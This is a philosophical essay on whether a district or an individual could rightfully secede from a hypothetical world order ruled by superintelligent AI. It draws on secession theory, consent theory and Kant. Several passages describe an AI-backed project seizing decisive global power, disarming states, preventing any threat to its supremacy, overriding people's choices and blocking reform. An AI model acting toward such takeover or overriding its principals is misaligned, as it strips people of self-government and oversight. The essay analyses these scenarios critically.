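# Would there be a right to secede from a world order governed by AI?

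## What leaving an AI-governed order would mean

Secession is a group's withdrawal, with territory, from the jurisdiction of its sovereign (usually a state) in order to govern itself there. Norway seceded from Sweden by agreement in 1905. The Baltic republics left the Soviet Union in 1991, taking back land it had seized. Philosophers neglected the subject until fairly recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, and they still disagree about when a group has a right to leave. Their theories are about secession from states, in a world where a region that leaves one state becomes another.

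Some writers on AI think a single system may one day rule the whole world, with a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, making or enforcing the final decisions. In this report, "AI-governed order", or "the order", means such a system. No such order exists, and philosophers of secession don't appear to have asked whether anyone would have a right to leave one, so any answer has to draw on theories made for states.

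### Why some authors expect a single order

The most direct argument comes from *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note assumes that a project run by a company or by one or more governments builds the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can). It also assumes that alignment works, meaning developers can make the AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. The project must then decide who has final authority over the AI. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AI and the systems built after it.

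An intelligence explosion comes next, in which AI speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence. If the explosion is large enough, the project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that would let it dominate the world completely. Forethought suggests that the project might then, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, prevent anyone else from building superintelligence, and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The project could choose to hand power back after that, but nobody could force it to.

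The note presents all this with heavy caveats. AGI might change little for a while, a misaligned AI might take over, or countries might coordinate. The likelihood of a world government depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is, which Forethought concedes nobody knows. A private company is the least likely to form one, since its own government could seize it first. Even a government's project might have to share its AI if other countries threatened war or withheld chipmaking equipment. The note is work in progress, from a line of research its author doesn't plan to continue, and its policy conclusions are tentative. Two of them matter to anyone who might later want to leave. The note recommends that countries outside the project get credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty, and that the project run under an interim arrangement with a binding agreement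 to renegotiate it, as the satellite organisation Intelsat once did.

In Forethought's story, people still rule and use AI as their instrument. An order becomes AI-governed only if they also hand the final decisions, or their enforcement, to the AI itself. Public discussion treats that step as a real possibility. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that machines could take over key decisions across global society, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's chief AI officer rejecting a "handover" of society to AI.

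The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the general idea two decades earlier. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. It needn't be oppressive, or even noticeable. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people to their own affairs. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he calls the question open.

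If the order can prevent any threat to its supremacy, as Bostrom's definition requires, it can presumably stop any district from leaving, so a district could leave only with its permission. Bostrom also says that a world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within its reach. By the same reasoning, a truly independent district on Earth, however small, would end the singleton. The order could avoid that by keeping the power to take the district back at will, but then the district's independence would be doubtful.

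Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that anything like this will happen. They point out that history contains no example of a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. They also see no obvious path to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, where elections, separated powers and individual rights work against such consolidation. The lack of historical examples is weak evidence, because the scenario depends on unprecedented technology. The argument about democratic institutions is stronger, and Forethought partly accepts it, since it expects governments to rein in a company that grows too powerful.

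Few numerical estimates exist. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment. Torges says that his ranges are wide and rest partly on gut feeling. The estimate also concerns rule by a few people, which could happen without any AI holding final authority.

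### The district and the city resident

A hypothetical case makes the theories easier to apply. An AI-governed order rules 8 billion people. Twenty years ago it disarmed a state of 10 million without bloodshed and absorbed it. Now a district of that former state wants to leave and govern itself. The district has 400,000 residents, 300,000 of them adults.

The order has violated no basic rights in the district, but it overrides residents' choices about medicine and schooling on the grounds that they would agree if they were better informed. Writers on AI alignment use the term "extrapolated volition" for a related idea, what people would want if they knew more and thought further. The district has never asked for autonomy, which would let it govern itself on a list of matters while the order kept final jurisdiction.

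Two more facts make the claim harder to justify. The district has 5% of the world's reserves of a metal used in chips but only 0.005% of the world's population, which gives it a thousand times its per-capita share. Life expectancy there is 95, but would be about 80 without the order's medicine.

Separately, one resident of a city wants to leave the order alone. She has no group behind her and claims no territory.

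### Secession and the things it resembles

If the district's residents moved away, they would be emigrating. They would leave the order's jurisdiction, if there were anywhere outside it to go, but the land would remain under it. Secession needs more justification because it removes the land as well. The sovereign loses territory, and residents who want to stay under the old rule come under a new one. The city resident's wish is closer to emigration than to secession.

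A revolution would aim to replace the whole order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* uses the word only for extraconstitutional attempts to destroy a government and replace it throughout its territory. *Secession versus Revolution* (2020) contrasts Quebec's secessionists, who do not want to take over the government in Ottawa and rule Vancouver, with the French and Russian revolutions, which were about who would control the entire country. A district that secedes leaves the AI in charge of everyone else, so its demand may be more modest than a revolutionary's, but it does nothing for people elsewhere who also dislike the order.

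Civil disobedience is more modest still. The most widely accepted account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* takes from John Rawls, defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. Those who practise it generally respect the regime and accept the legal consequences. Parents in the district who openly kept their children out of the order's schools, and accepted the penalty, would fit this definition. Rawls adds, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, that such people address the majority's sense of justice. It's unclear how well this applies if an AI makes the final decisions, because persuading the majority may then change nothing.

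Autonomy within the order is the remaining alternative and the likeliest compromise. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, on whether Quebec could leave Canada unilaterally, the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished internal self-determination, a people's pursuit of its own development within an existing state, from external self-determination, which can take the form of secession. The court found that under international law, self-determination is normally internal, and the external kind is allowed only in extreme cases. The order could similarly return control of schools and clinics to the district while keeping the final say over matters such as weapons. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies to guard against going wrong everywhere at once.

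A single order governing the whole world would rule out one form of secession. In irredentist secession, a region leaves one state to join a neighbour, typically one where its own ethnic group predominates, and under a world order there would be no neighbour to join. The district could only try what the encyclopedia calls secession in the classic sense, in which it sets up a new state on part of the territory and the old sovereign continues to govern the rest.

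### What kind of right is at issue

If the order agreed to let the district go, the parties would still have to negotiate terms and consider other people's safety, but the central dispute would be over. Most of the philosophical argument concerns unilateral secession, which happens without the existing sovereign's consent.

A group's "right" to secede unilaterally can mean two things. It can be a mere permission, or "liberty-right", which means that the group does nothing wrong by seceding. Or it can be a "claim-right", which means that others, including the state it leaves, have a duty not to prevent it from seceding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes writers on secession for rarely distinguishing the two. According to the entry, they describe a hypothetical case and report an intuition that the group may leave, but don't say whether anyone would be wrong to stop it.

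The difference between a permission and a claim-right matters a great deal to the district. If it has only a permission to secede, it does no wrong by declaring independence, but the order may also do no wrong by ending that independence. A permission is of some use against an ordinary state, which may be too weak or distracted to intervene. It would be of very little use against a superintelligent AI, so the district needs a claim-right.

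Having a right to leave is also different from having the power to leave. Some argued before the Canadian court that Quebec could secede because it might succeed in practice, by controlling its territory and winning recognition from other countries. The court answered that practical success doesn't create a legal right. The district has no power to leave, but that doesn't determine whether the order ought to let it.

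Even a claim-right can be overridden. Hardly anyone would defend an absolute right to secede, because it would oblige others to stand aside even if the result were a war or a massacre. The encyclopedia therefore treats the right as pro tanto, meaning that it holds unless stronger considerations defeat it. A theory of secession has to explain both what gives a group the right and what defeats it. Theories that disagree about what grounds the right can still agree about what defeats it, and may then reach the same verdict in practice. If the district has a pro tanto right, the burden is on the order to identify the consideration that overrides it.

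### Two families of theory

Remedial-right theories model secession on revolution, allowing a group to secede unilaterally only as a last resort against serious and persistent injustice. They hold that a sufficiently just state has rightful jurisdiction over everyone in its territory, including would-be secessionists, and loses it by failing to provide that justice. Allen Buchanan, the most prominent defender, includes large-scale violations of basic rights, unjust annexation and the persistent breach of autonomy agreements among the qualifying injustices. Supporters like that this gives states an incentive to behave justly, since a just state cannot rightfully be broken up by unilateral secession. The theory can still allow secession by consent where there has been no injustice, as the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry emphasize. The district's case looks weak, because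 its residents' basic rights are intact and it can hardly claim secession is a last resort when it has never asked for autonomy. Its best argument concerns how the order took over the old state.

Primary-right theories are the other half of a division that Michel Seymour's *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007) credits to Buchanan. They accept injustice as one ground for leaving, but not the only one. Some give the right to groups of a certain kind, most often nations. Others, known as choice or plebiscitary theories, give it to any territorial majority that votes to leave, provided that both the new state and what remains of the old one can do the basic work of government. The philosopher Margaret Moore's view is somewhere between the two. She gives a claim to self-government to a political "people", a group that shares a political identity, has a history of cooperation, can govern a territory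 and occupies it justly. The district would have a stronger case under primary-right theories, particularly choice theories, because it wouldn't need a grievance. It is harder to say whether its residents are a people in Moore's sense, because the political community they once belonged to had 10 million members.

Another idea is that a permanent political minority may have a right to secede. In a democracy, people who lose a vote can hope to win the next one, but a permanent minority can't. According to the encyclopedia, the idea is plausible, but nobody has yet worked it out in as much detail as the other theories. It would apply oddly under an AI that makes the final decisions, since the majority might have no more hope of prevailing than the district does.

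### What a judge would have to decide

It makes sense to ask what could give the district a right before asking what could defeat it. A judge of the two claims would therefore need answers to these questions, in roughly this order:

1. Did the district's residents ever consent to the order's rule, and does staying put count as consent when there is nowhere else to go?
2. Has the order done them an injustice serious enough to justify leaving, either when it absorbed their state or since?
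3. Does it wrong them by overriding their choices about medicine and schooling, even if they really would agree once better informed?
4. If there is no such injustice, is a majority of the district's 300,000 adults enough?
5. Could the district govern itself adequately without the order's AI, and does the loss of about fifteen years of life expectancy count against it?
6. Which land could it take, and would the metal under that land belong to it?
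7. Do its residents owe it to the rest of the world to stay and support the order, if the order is just?
8. Would an independent district be dangerous enough to other people to defeat whatever right it has?
9. Does the city resident, who asks for no territory, have a better claim than the district or a worse one?
10. Who should judge all this, and by what procedure, when the most capable judge available is also the party that the claimants want to leave?

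## Consent and exit when there is nowhere else to go

A defender could first claim that the district's residents have already agreed to the order's rule. Nobody signed anything when the order absorbed their state, so the agreement would have to be tacit, meaning that others infer it from what the residents do, and they have stayed for twenty years. If staying counts as agreeing, they need a reason to go back on the agreement, and a preference for self-government might not be enough.

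### The argument from residence

The oldest version of the argument that staying implies consent comes from Plato, in *The Speech of the Laws*, a passage of his dialogue *Crito*. An Athenian court has condemned Socrates to death, and he is considering whether to escape. He imagines the Laws of Athens arguing with him. They say that any Athenian who comes of age, sees how the city works and dislikes it may take his goods and go to a colony or any other city, and that anyone who knows this and stays has made an implied contract to obey. They consider Socrates an especially clear case because he had his children in Athens, left the city only for military service and one trip to the Isthmus, and could have proposed banishment as his penalty at the trial.

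Locke (1689) argues in *Second Treatise of Government* that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even without living there. He may own land, lodge for a week or just travel on the highway, and he is bound only while that enjoyment lasts. A landowner who has given only tacit consent may give up his land and join another commonwealth, or agree with others to begin a new one wherever they can find land that is "free and unpossessed". Express consent normally makes someone a subject for life.

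In both versions the person who leaves has somewhere to go and does not take the territory with him. The Athenian takes his goods. Locke's landowner leaves his land behind, because land that an owner brings into a commonwealth stays under its government for as long as the commonwealth lasts, and later owners take it on that condition. So even if nobody in the district had consented, Locke's account would free them to leave but would not obviously free them to take the district with them. But his rule about land has a gap that helps them. Land enters a commonwealth when its owner joins, and the district's landowners never joined the order, which disarmed their state. Locke says he is describing governments that began peacefully, and he leaves conquest to discuss elsewhere.

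### Hume's ship

Hume replies in *Of the Original Contract* that staying can imply consent only where people believe they can choose whether to stay. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot freely choose to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't freely consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea and dying.

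A superintelligent AI could remove the peasant's obstacles by translating every language and paying every fare. He could then travel anywhere he liked, but the same order would govern him when he arrived. The comparison with the ship exaggerates how trapped people with money are under ordinary states, but it would describe everyone's position under a world order fairly accurately, even if life there were comfortable.

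Locke's empty places don't help much either. Hume points out that people who settle an uninhabited region soon find that their old prince still claims them as subjects, and an order that controls the allocation of territory could also claim settlers on the seabed or the Moon. Hume thinks the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who moves to a country already knowing its laws, but a world order has no foreigners. He also imagines a usurper who rules for ten or a dozen years without opposition, and denies that living under him from necessity amounts to consent. The district's twenty quiet years are weak evidence of consent for the same reason.

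Hume was writing about kings and their subjects, but his objection extends naturally to a single world sovereign:

1. Staying under a ruler shows consent only if the person could have withheld consent by leaving.
2. To leave a ruler, a person must go to live somewhere the ruler does not govern.
3. The order governs every place where people can live.
4. So nobody under the order can withhold consent by leaving.
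5. So staying under the order does not show consent.

Step 3 follows from what a world order is, and step 2 is hard to deny, so a defender of the order has to dispute step 1.

### Staying willingly behind a locked door

In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) argues that people can stay somewhere voluntarily even if they can't leave. He borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he longs to see, and stays willingly. Puryear concludes that people stay voluntarily if they want to stay, and involuntarily if they stay only because they can't go. He contrasts the man with Michael Otsuka's example of a woman who climbs a tree to escape a flood. The tree appeals to her only because the flood is worse, so she acts under duress. Puryear thinks most Americans like living in the United States for its own sake, and he guesses that fewer than 10% would leave if they could.

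Many of the order's 8 billion subjects would probably pass this test, but so would the secessionists, which is a problem for the test. They want to stay where they live and end the order's authority there. Puryear specifies that people consent if they willingly remain in the territory, whatever they think of the state's authority. By this test, a committed secessionist consents, by living at home, to the government she is trying to get rid of. In a world of many states, one can at least reply that she prefers living at home under this government to living elsewhere under another. Under the order there is no other government to live under, so her wish to go on living on Earth is no evidence of who should rule it.

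Two of Puryear's other examples have a different problem. A sign at a port terminal in Barbados says that anyone who enters consents to a search, and a party host announces that guests who stay past ten agree to help pay for the cleaning. Most people would accept that the visitor and the guests have consented. But the port authority and the host already have rightful control of the premises. The order can attach conditions to living in the district only if it already has authority over the district, which is what is in dispute.

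Some of Puryear's supporting claims also depend on there being many states. He argues that people who know that entering a foreign country means accepting its laws should realise that remaining in their own means the same. Someone born under a world order has never entered another sovereign's territory. He admits that a desire to stay doesn't count if it comes from manipulation that bypasses a person's reason. An order that overrides parents about schooling would have every opportunity to manipulate people in this way, although nothing in the case suggests that it has. He also quotes Rousseau, who thought residence implied consent only in a free state, because "lack of refuge", among other things, can keep people somewhere against their will.

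### How cheap an exit has to be

The order could address all this by providing a way out, such as a reserve on Earth or a habitat in space. But as with an independent district, the exit would be real only if the order gave up the final say there, which would end its monopoly.

Suppose the order accepts that. A set of conditions that the philosopher A. John Simmons proposed in 1976 gives a way to judge the offer. In his example, a company chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. According to the summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, silence like this counts as consent only if:

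- the person knows that the situation calls for consent;
- there is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object;
- it is clear when that period ends;
- the means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy;
- objecting does not have extremely detrimental consequences.

"Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" argues that silence counts as consent only under five conditions. People must know that their consent is being sought, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know when that period ends. Objecting must also be reasonably easy, and its consequences must not be extremely harmful. A chairman who required objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow would break the last two conditions. An AI-governed world order could meet the first three by sending every resident a letter on her eighteenth birthday, giving her a year to decide. Whether it met the last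 two would depend on how easily she could leave and what would happen to her if she did.

Transport and housing could be free, but what the leavers would lose is harder to deal with. If the reserve had no access to the order's medicine, life expectancy there might be about 80 instead of 95. Living to 80 isn't much like drowning, and plenty of people today would be glad of it, but fifteen years is a lot to give up to withhold consent. The reason for the loss also matters. If the medicine only works when the order runs the hospitals, the loss is a consequence of independence. If the order could sell the medicine but refuses to, the loss looks more like a penalty, and the order is using its position as the only supplier. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, says that consent isn't binding if someone extracts it by coercion, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage.

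How much an observer can learn from residence depends on how hard it is to leave. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20% of adults reject the order's rule, and 1% of those who accept it would move to the reserve anyway. If exit is so difficult that 95% of the rejecters stay, they make up 19.3% of the remaining population, and residence is almost no evidence of acceptance. If exit is easy enough that only 10% of them stay, they make up about 2.5%, and it's reasonable to presume that any given resident accepts the order. With no exit, the figure remains 20%, and residence is no evidence of acceptance.

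Even if leaving were easy, staying would only be evidence of approval, which Simmons distinguishes from consent. Consent is an act that gives another person a special right, and people can approve of a government without performing that act. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, requires less, treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that contrary evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, drops residence as the basis for consent and explores tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Cíbik's version would suit the order well, since it doesn't seem to require an exit. But neither version would show that a district consents when its residents are openly asking to leave, because their demand would rebut Davis's presumption and is itself active dissent.

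### Hypothetical consent and accepted benefits

The order could argue that the residents would consent if they were reasonable and well informed, rather than point to anything they have done. It already justifies its decisions about medicine and schooling this way. The philosopher Jean Hampton suggests that theories of hypothetical consent, such as Rawls's, imply a "Platonic" conception of authority, after the rule of especially wise and virtuous philosopher-kings in Plato's *Republic*. That seems right about the order. If it claims that well-informed people would accept its rule, then its authority rests on the quality of that rule, and the consent adds nothing. Simmons also says that behaviour showing someone would consent if asked is not itself consent, and the district's residents would probably refuse if asked.

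The argument from benefits is more serious, because the order provides enormous ones. The Laws in the *Crito* remind Socrates that they brought him up and educated him, and the order could make a similar claim about anyone under twenty in the district. Locke, surprisingly, offers this argument little help. He thinks people owe a government obedience while they enjoy its protection, but that living quietly under its laws and enjoying its privileges doesn't make them members of the society, since a foreigner can do both all his life and remain a foreigner.

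Simmons allows that some acts may create the same obligations as consent without being consent, and accepting a benefit could be one of them. The residents might owe the order something for their medicine. But that obligation doesn't clearly require them to stay, since they might fulfill it or stop taking the medicine. They also may not have accepted much, because the order overrides their medical choices, and people who can't refuse a treatment receive it without accepting it.

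### Authority without consent

So the district's residents have probably not consented, and neither has the city resident, for the same reasons. But it doesn't follow that anyone may secede.

Hume would resist the inference. He calls consent the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists, but says it hardly ever does, so governments must have some other foundation. He argues that people should obey because society can't survive without government, and government can't survive without obedience. Basing obedience on a promise adds nothing, in his view, because the reason to keep promises is that society would fall apart if people didn't, and that reason justifies obedience directly. He also gives considerable weight to present possession, because changes of government bring disorder. That would favor the order, which has held power for twenty years and kept the peace.

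This is a good argument for having a government, but a weaker one for having this particular government everywhere. Hume concedes that the general obligation to obey is strong, but that it is often uncertain which ruler people owe it to. The district still plans to have magistrates. If it could govern itself and keep the peace, both sides of the new border would have the government Hume considers necessary, and the order would have to base its claim on possession and the risk of disorder.

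Simmons is less accommodating than Hume. He thinks that few if any citizens of ordinary states have consented, expressly or tacitly, and in *Consent Theory for Libertarians* (2005) he defends the view that political obligation and state legitimacy depend on actual consent. If both claims are right, most existing states, as well as the order, would lack legitimate authority over most of their people. The residents would still need an argument for the land. One person alone can object that the order has no authority over her, but secession would also bind neighbours who voted against it to a new government they never consented to.

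### A new state with only one neighbour

Even someone with a right to leave the order can't emigrate unless there is another state to receive her. Secession avoids this problem because it creates the other state. Locke thought that history was full of people withdrawing from the government they were born under and setting up new ones, and that without this liberty there would have been "only one universal monarchy". He meant that as an absurd consequence, but it would be the actual situation of a district trying to secede from a world order.

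Whether a breakaway territory counts as a state depends partly on international law. The usual starting point is the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states that lists four criteria. The first two are a permanent population and a defined territory. The district has 400,000 people, far more than several members of the United Nations, and it could use its present boundary. The third is a government. The district's government would need to actually control the territory, which might be difficult if the order's AI still operated the hospitals and the power grid.

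The fourth criterion is the capacity to enter into relations with "the other states". The district would have only one other state to deal with, but the sensible reading is that one is enough, since a treaty needs only two parties. If the criterion required other states actually to exist, the order itself would fail it today and would meet it only once the district left. The criterion does require independence, but small countries have long been legally independent beside neighbours that could overrun them. The district would have trouble meeting the criterion if the order claimed a standing right to overrule it, because it could then conduct foreign relations only with the order's permission.

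Lawyers also disagree about what recognition does. Under the declaratory theory, which the Montevideo Convention adopts, a state exists once it meets the criteria, and other states merely acknowledge the fact. Under the constitutive theory, recognition by existing states creates the new state. Today the difference is often manageable, because the parent state is only one of nearly two hundred states that can grant recognition. Serbia refuses to recognise Kosovo, for example, but many other countries recognise it.

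If the world order were the only existing state, the constitutive theory, which makes statehood depend on recognition by other states, would let it veto any new state without giving a reason. Unilateral secession would then be legally impossible. Two districts couldn't get round this by leaving on the same day and recognising each other, since neither would yet be a state whose recognition counted. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht softened the theory by arguing that existing states have a legal duty to recognise a community that meets the criteria for statehood. If the order had that duty, it would be breaking the law by refusing, though the community still wouldn't be a state.

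The declaratory theory is better for the district but doesn't make it safe. The district would need an effective government, and its government would be effective only for as long as the superintelligent AI left it alone. So the district still needs a claim-right against the order on either theory.

If the district became independent, residents who disliked the new government could move back to territory the order governs, so staying would be some evidence of consent. If the district accepted immigrants, some of the order's other subjects could leave too. A district of 400,000 people couldn't take many of the other 8 billion, but the order would have a slightly better claim to rule by consent than it had before losing the district.

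### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Some reasons for wanting a second sovereign also have nothing to do with consent. Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that many separate states, even with the risk of war between them, are better than one power that absorbs the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as government spreads over more territory, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys "the seed of good" before collapsing into anarchy.

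Scholars disagree about what Kant feared in a world state. Fang (2024) discusses several readings in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*. Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant objected only to forming a world state by violence, and Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. Fang answers that Kant believed civil societies had usually begun in violence and didn't think this made them despotic. On Fang's reading, the danger lies in how a world state would develop once it existed, even if people had set it up voluntarily and on republican lines.

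Fang's first reason is that world affairs are so remote from ordinary life that people would stop paying attention to them, and the public criticism Kant relied on to restrain rulers would fade. The second is that a world state would have no outside competition. Kant thought the danger of war moderated despotism, because a state needs wealth to be powerful and can't produce wealth without allowing some freedom. A ruler with no rivals would lose that reason to allow his subjects some freedom.

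The district might do little to fix the order's lack of competition, which is an obvious worry. In Kant's mechanism, wealth depends on free people, but in Forethought's scenario AI does almost all the work, and a ruler with such an economy could probably repress its subjects and stay rich. An independent district of 400,000 people wouldn't frighten that ruler into behaving well. At most, it could show everyone else how people live without the order. Kant's expectation that despotism ends in anarchy is also less convincing here, because Fang treats the difficulty of governing a large territory as something technology can solve, so a despotic AI might last a very long time.

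Kant's definition of despotism is more useful to the district. He calls a government despotic when the same agent makes and carries out the laws, because that agent can then replace the law with its private will at any moment. By that standard, an AI that did both would be a despot however kindly it treated people, but it might not be one if it only enforced laws made by a separate human legislature.

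None of this amounts to a right to secede. Kant denied that a constitution could authorise anyone to resist the supreme commander, and he believed people have a duty to enter a state. His argument works better as a reason for people who have not yet built a world order to leave some countries outside it.

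## Which injustices would justify leaving

Injustice might entitle the district's residents to secede even if a lack of consent doesn't by itself, and it is a more widely accepted ground. Allen Buchanan developed his remedial-right theory in *Secession* (1991), "Theories of Secession" (1997), and *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004).

### How Buchanan's theory works

Buchanan compares secession with revolution because both break up an existing authority, often violently, and so need a strong justification. Sanjaume, in *Liberal Democracy and Secession*, traces the comparison to Locke, who thought people could rise up against a tyrant. Under remedial-right theory, they may do so in one part of the tyrant's territory.

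The theory has to explain why an unjust state should lose land rather than apologise or pay compensation. Buchanan answers that a state is entitled to its territory because it provides justice. According to *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination*, he expects such a state to provide adequate protection of human rights, democracy and justice.

The 1997 article treats a theory of secession as a proposed rule for international institutions, and asks what would happen if they adopted it. Seymour lists the article's four criteria in *Secession as a Remedial Right*:

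- the rule has a realistic prospect of adoption in the foreseeable future;
- it fits the morally progressive principles of existing international law;
- it doesn't create perverse incentives;
- people from very different cultures can accept its moral basis.

Buchanan thinks his theory meets these criteria better than primary-right theories do. States are unlikely to adopt a rule that lets any nation leave. Such a rule would also tempt governments to deny regions their own institutions, in case those institutions later supported a claim to independence.

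The realism criterion works badly under a world order. It tests whether existing lawmakers might accept a rule, and the only lawmaker would be the party the district wants to leave. Critics objected to the criterion even for ordinary states. Kai Nielsen called it realpolitik, and Margaret Moore pointed out that the rights of slaves and women would once have failed it. According to *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination*, Buchanan doesn't mention the criterion in his 2004 book.

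The incentive to govern justly is also weaker, because an order that can stop any district from leaving does not risk breaking up. The rule would influence such an order only if the AI cared about having a rightful claim to rule, or if people could enforce the rule against it.

### Violations of basic rights

Large-scale, persistent violations of basic human rights are the least controversial ground for secession, and the only one under the strictest remedial theories. The 1991 book gives the example of a group of Polish Jews who fought between 1941 and 1945 to keep a sanctuary state in part of German-occupied Poland. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, John Tomasi's review of the book, explains that the group needed no earlier title to the land because their need to escape extermination gave them a claim to it.

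If an AI-governed world order began murdering people, its victims would meet the last-resort condition more easily than victims of an ordinary state, because they couldn't flee abroad. But they would also have far less chance of holding territory where they could be safe.

The order hasn't done anything like this to the district. But rule by an AI is hard to reconcile with the right to take part in the government of one's country. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone this right, directly or through freely chosen representatives, and Buchanan includes democracy among the things a state must protect. An AI that only enforced the laws of an elected legislature could respect it. If the AI makes the final decisions itself, elections may change nothing, and all 8 billion people have the same complaint as the district.

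It's unclear whether that complaint would justify secession. The usual examples of injustices that do are killings and gross abuses, and a remedial theorist could reply that a wrong done equally to everyone calls for reform of the whole order rather than secession. That reply is convincing only if reform is possible. If the AI can block every attempt to change how it governs, residents may regain a vote that counts only if their district leaves.

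### Annexation without bloodshed

Buchanan also thinks a group may secede if the state took its territory unjustly. He calls such a secession "simply the reappropriation, by the legitimate owner, of stolen property". Tomasi considers this perhaps the most powerful justification, because it directly gives the group a valid claim to land, which every secession needs.

The standard example is the Baltic republics. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and their governments let Soviet troops in almost without a fight. After staged elections, the Soviet Union had annexed all three by August. Many Western governments never recognised the annexation. When the republics regained their independence in 1991, they said they were restoring states that had never legally ceased to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the basis of such a claim straightforward,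 because the secessionists are taking back what international law recognised as theirs.

An annexation can therefore be unjust even if hardly anyone dies. The Baltic governments gave way because resistance was hopeless, and it would be even more hopeless against a superintelligent AI. So the lack of bloodshed when the order disarmed the district's old state is no evidence that the state agreed.

The order might answer that it had to act, perhaps because the old state was about to build a dangerous weapon or an uncontrollable AI of its own. If true, that could justify disarming the state, but absorbing it needs a separate justification. The Allies disarmed and occupied Japan after 1945, and Japan got its sovereignty back in 1952. The order could likewise have disarmed the old state and left its courts, schools and hospitals alone. Its defense would be stronger if the old state had been a brutal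 dictatorship, because Buchanan's ground applies only to legitimate states, but nothing in the case suggests that it was.

The order's strongest defence is that it has ruled well for twenty years, and on Buchanan's own theory a state gains its right to territory by providing justice. But if good government were enough, annexation would stop being a ground for secession as soon as the annexing power governed decently. On Anna Stilz's theory of territory, which the encyclopedia discusses, a state can gain a right to territory by ruling it justly only if nobody else already has a right to it. Under that restriction, the old state's right would prevent the order from gaining one, at least at first. Remedial-right theory seems to need a restriction like this, because a superintelligent AI might govern better than any existing state and could otherwise rightfully absorb them all.

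The AI also could not excuse itself by saying that a company or a government did the disarming and then gave it control. Buchanan's argument in the 1991 book also covers land that an earlier state seized and a later one inherited. His example is Bangladesh, a region that Britain conquered long before Pakistan existed and that left Pakistan in 1971.

### How long the claim lasts

Most borders result partly from old conquests, so claims based on annexation presumably weaken at some point. Buchanan calls this the problem of a "moral statute of limitations", and according to the encyclopedia, remedial theories that count annexation still need to solve it. The Baltic claims survived for 51 years. By contrast, the philosopher Chris Bertram argues in a blog post, *Secession* (2007), that Scots fail Buchanan's test because they suffered serious injustice only in the distant past, while Kosovo's Albanians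 pass it because they are recent victims.

The district's claim is fairly recent. Every adult there except the 18- and 19-year-olds was alive when the order took over, so if they lived in the old state, most of the claimants are the people the order wronged, not their descendants. It seems reasonable for the claim to weaken as those people die and others build their lives around the new arrangement. That will take a long time, because with a life expectancy of 95, many people who were 20 at the annexation will still be alive seventy years later.

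The residents' twenty years of silence shouldn't count heavily against them either. Foreign governments helped preserve the Baltic states' claims by refusing to recognise the Soviet annexation, but a world order would have no foreign governments to do that. If silence quickly ended a claim, an AI could gain the right to govern people by keeping them calm for a few decades.

### Who inherits the claim

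A more serious difficulty is that the district has only 400,000 of the 10 million people in the state that the order annexed. Estonia left the Soviet Union as a whole country, so an Estonian county leaving on its own would be a closer parallel.

Suppose someone steals a house that 25 people own jointly. One of the owners can insist that the thief give it back to all 25, but she can't insist on getting a bedroom for herself. By the same reasoning, the district's residents could demand that the order restore the old state, including their district. They would need a separate argument for leaving the old state, which may have treated them well.

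The other 9.6 million people could strengthen the district's position by giving up their claim to it. Then only the order would object, and its title is defective. They could also weaken the district's position by voting freely to remain in the order. If the old state's constitution would have let a majority approve a merger, the order could argue that the vote ratified the annexation for everyone, including the district. The strength of that argument would depend on how free the vote really was after twenty years of the order's schooling.

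The order acquired the 9.6 million residents without asking them, and nobody has asked them since. They have a good complaint about this, but only a partial claim to the land.

### Broken agreements and refused negotiations

Buchanan added broken autonomy agreements to his list in the 2004 book. The encyclopedia's example is Kosovo, whose autonomy Slobodan Milošević destroyed in 1989.

The district has no agreement with the order that the order could break. Other places might have one, since a project on its way to world power would have good reasons to promise other countries that it would respect their self-government. If the project persuaded a country to disarm with such a promise and then absorbed that country, the inhabitants could complain of both a broken agreement and an annexation.

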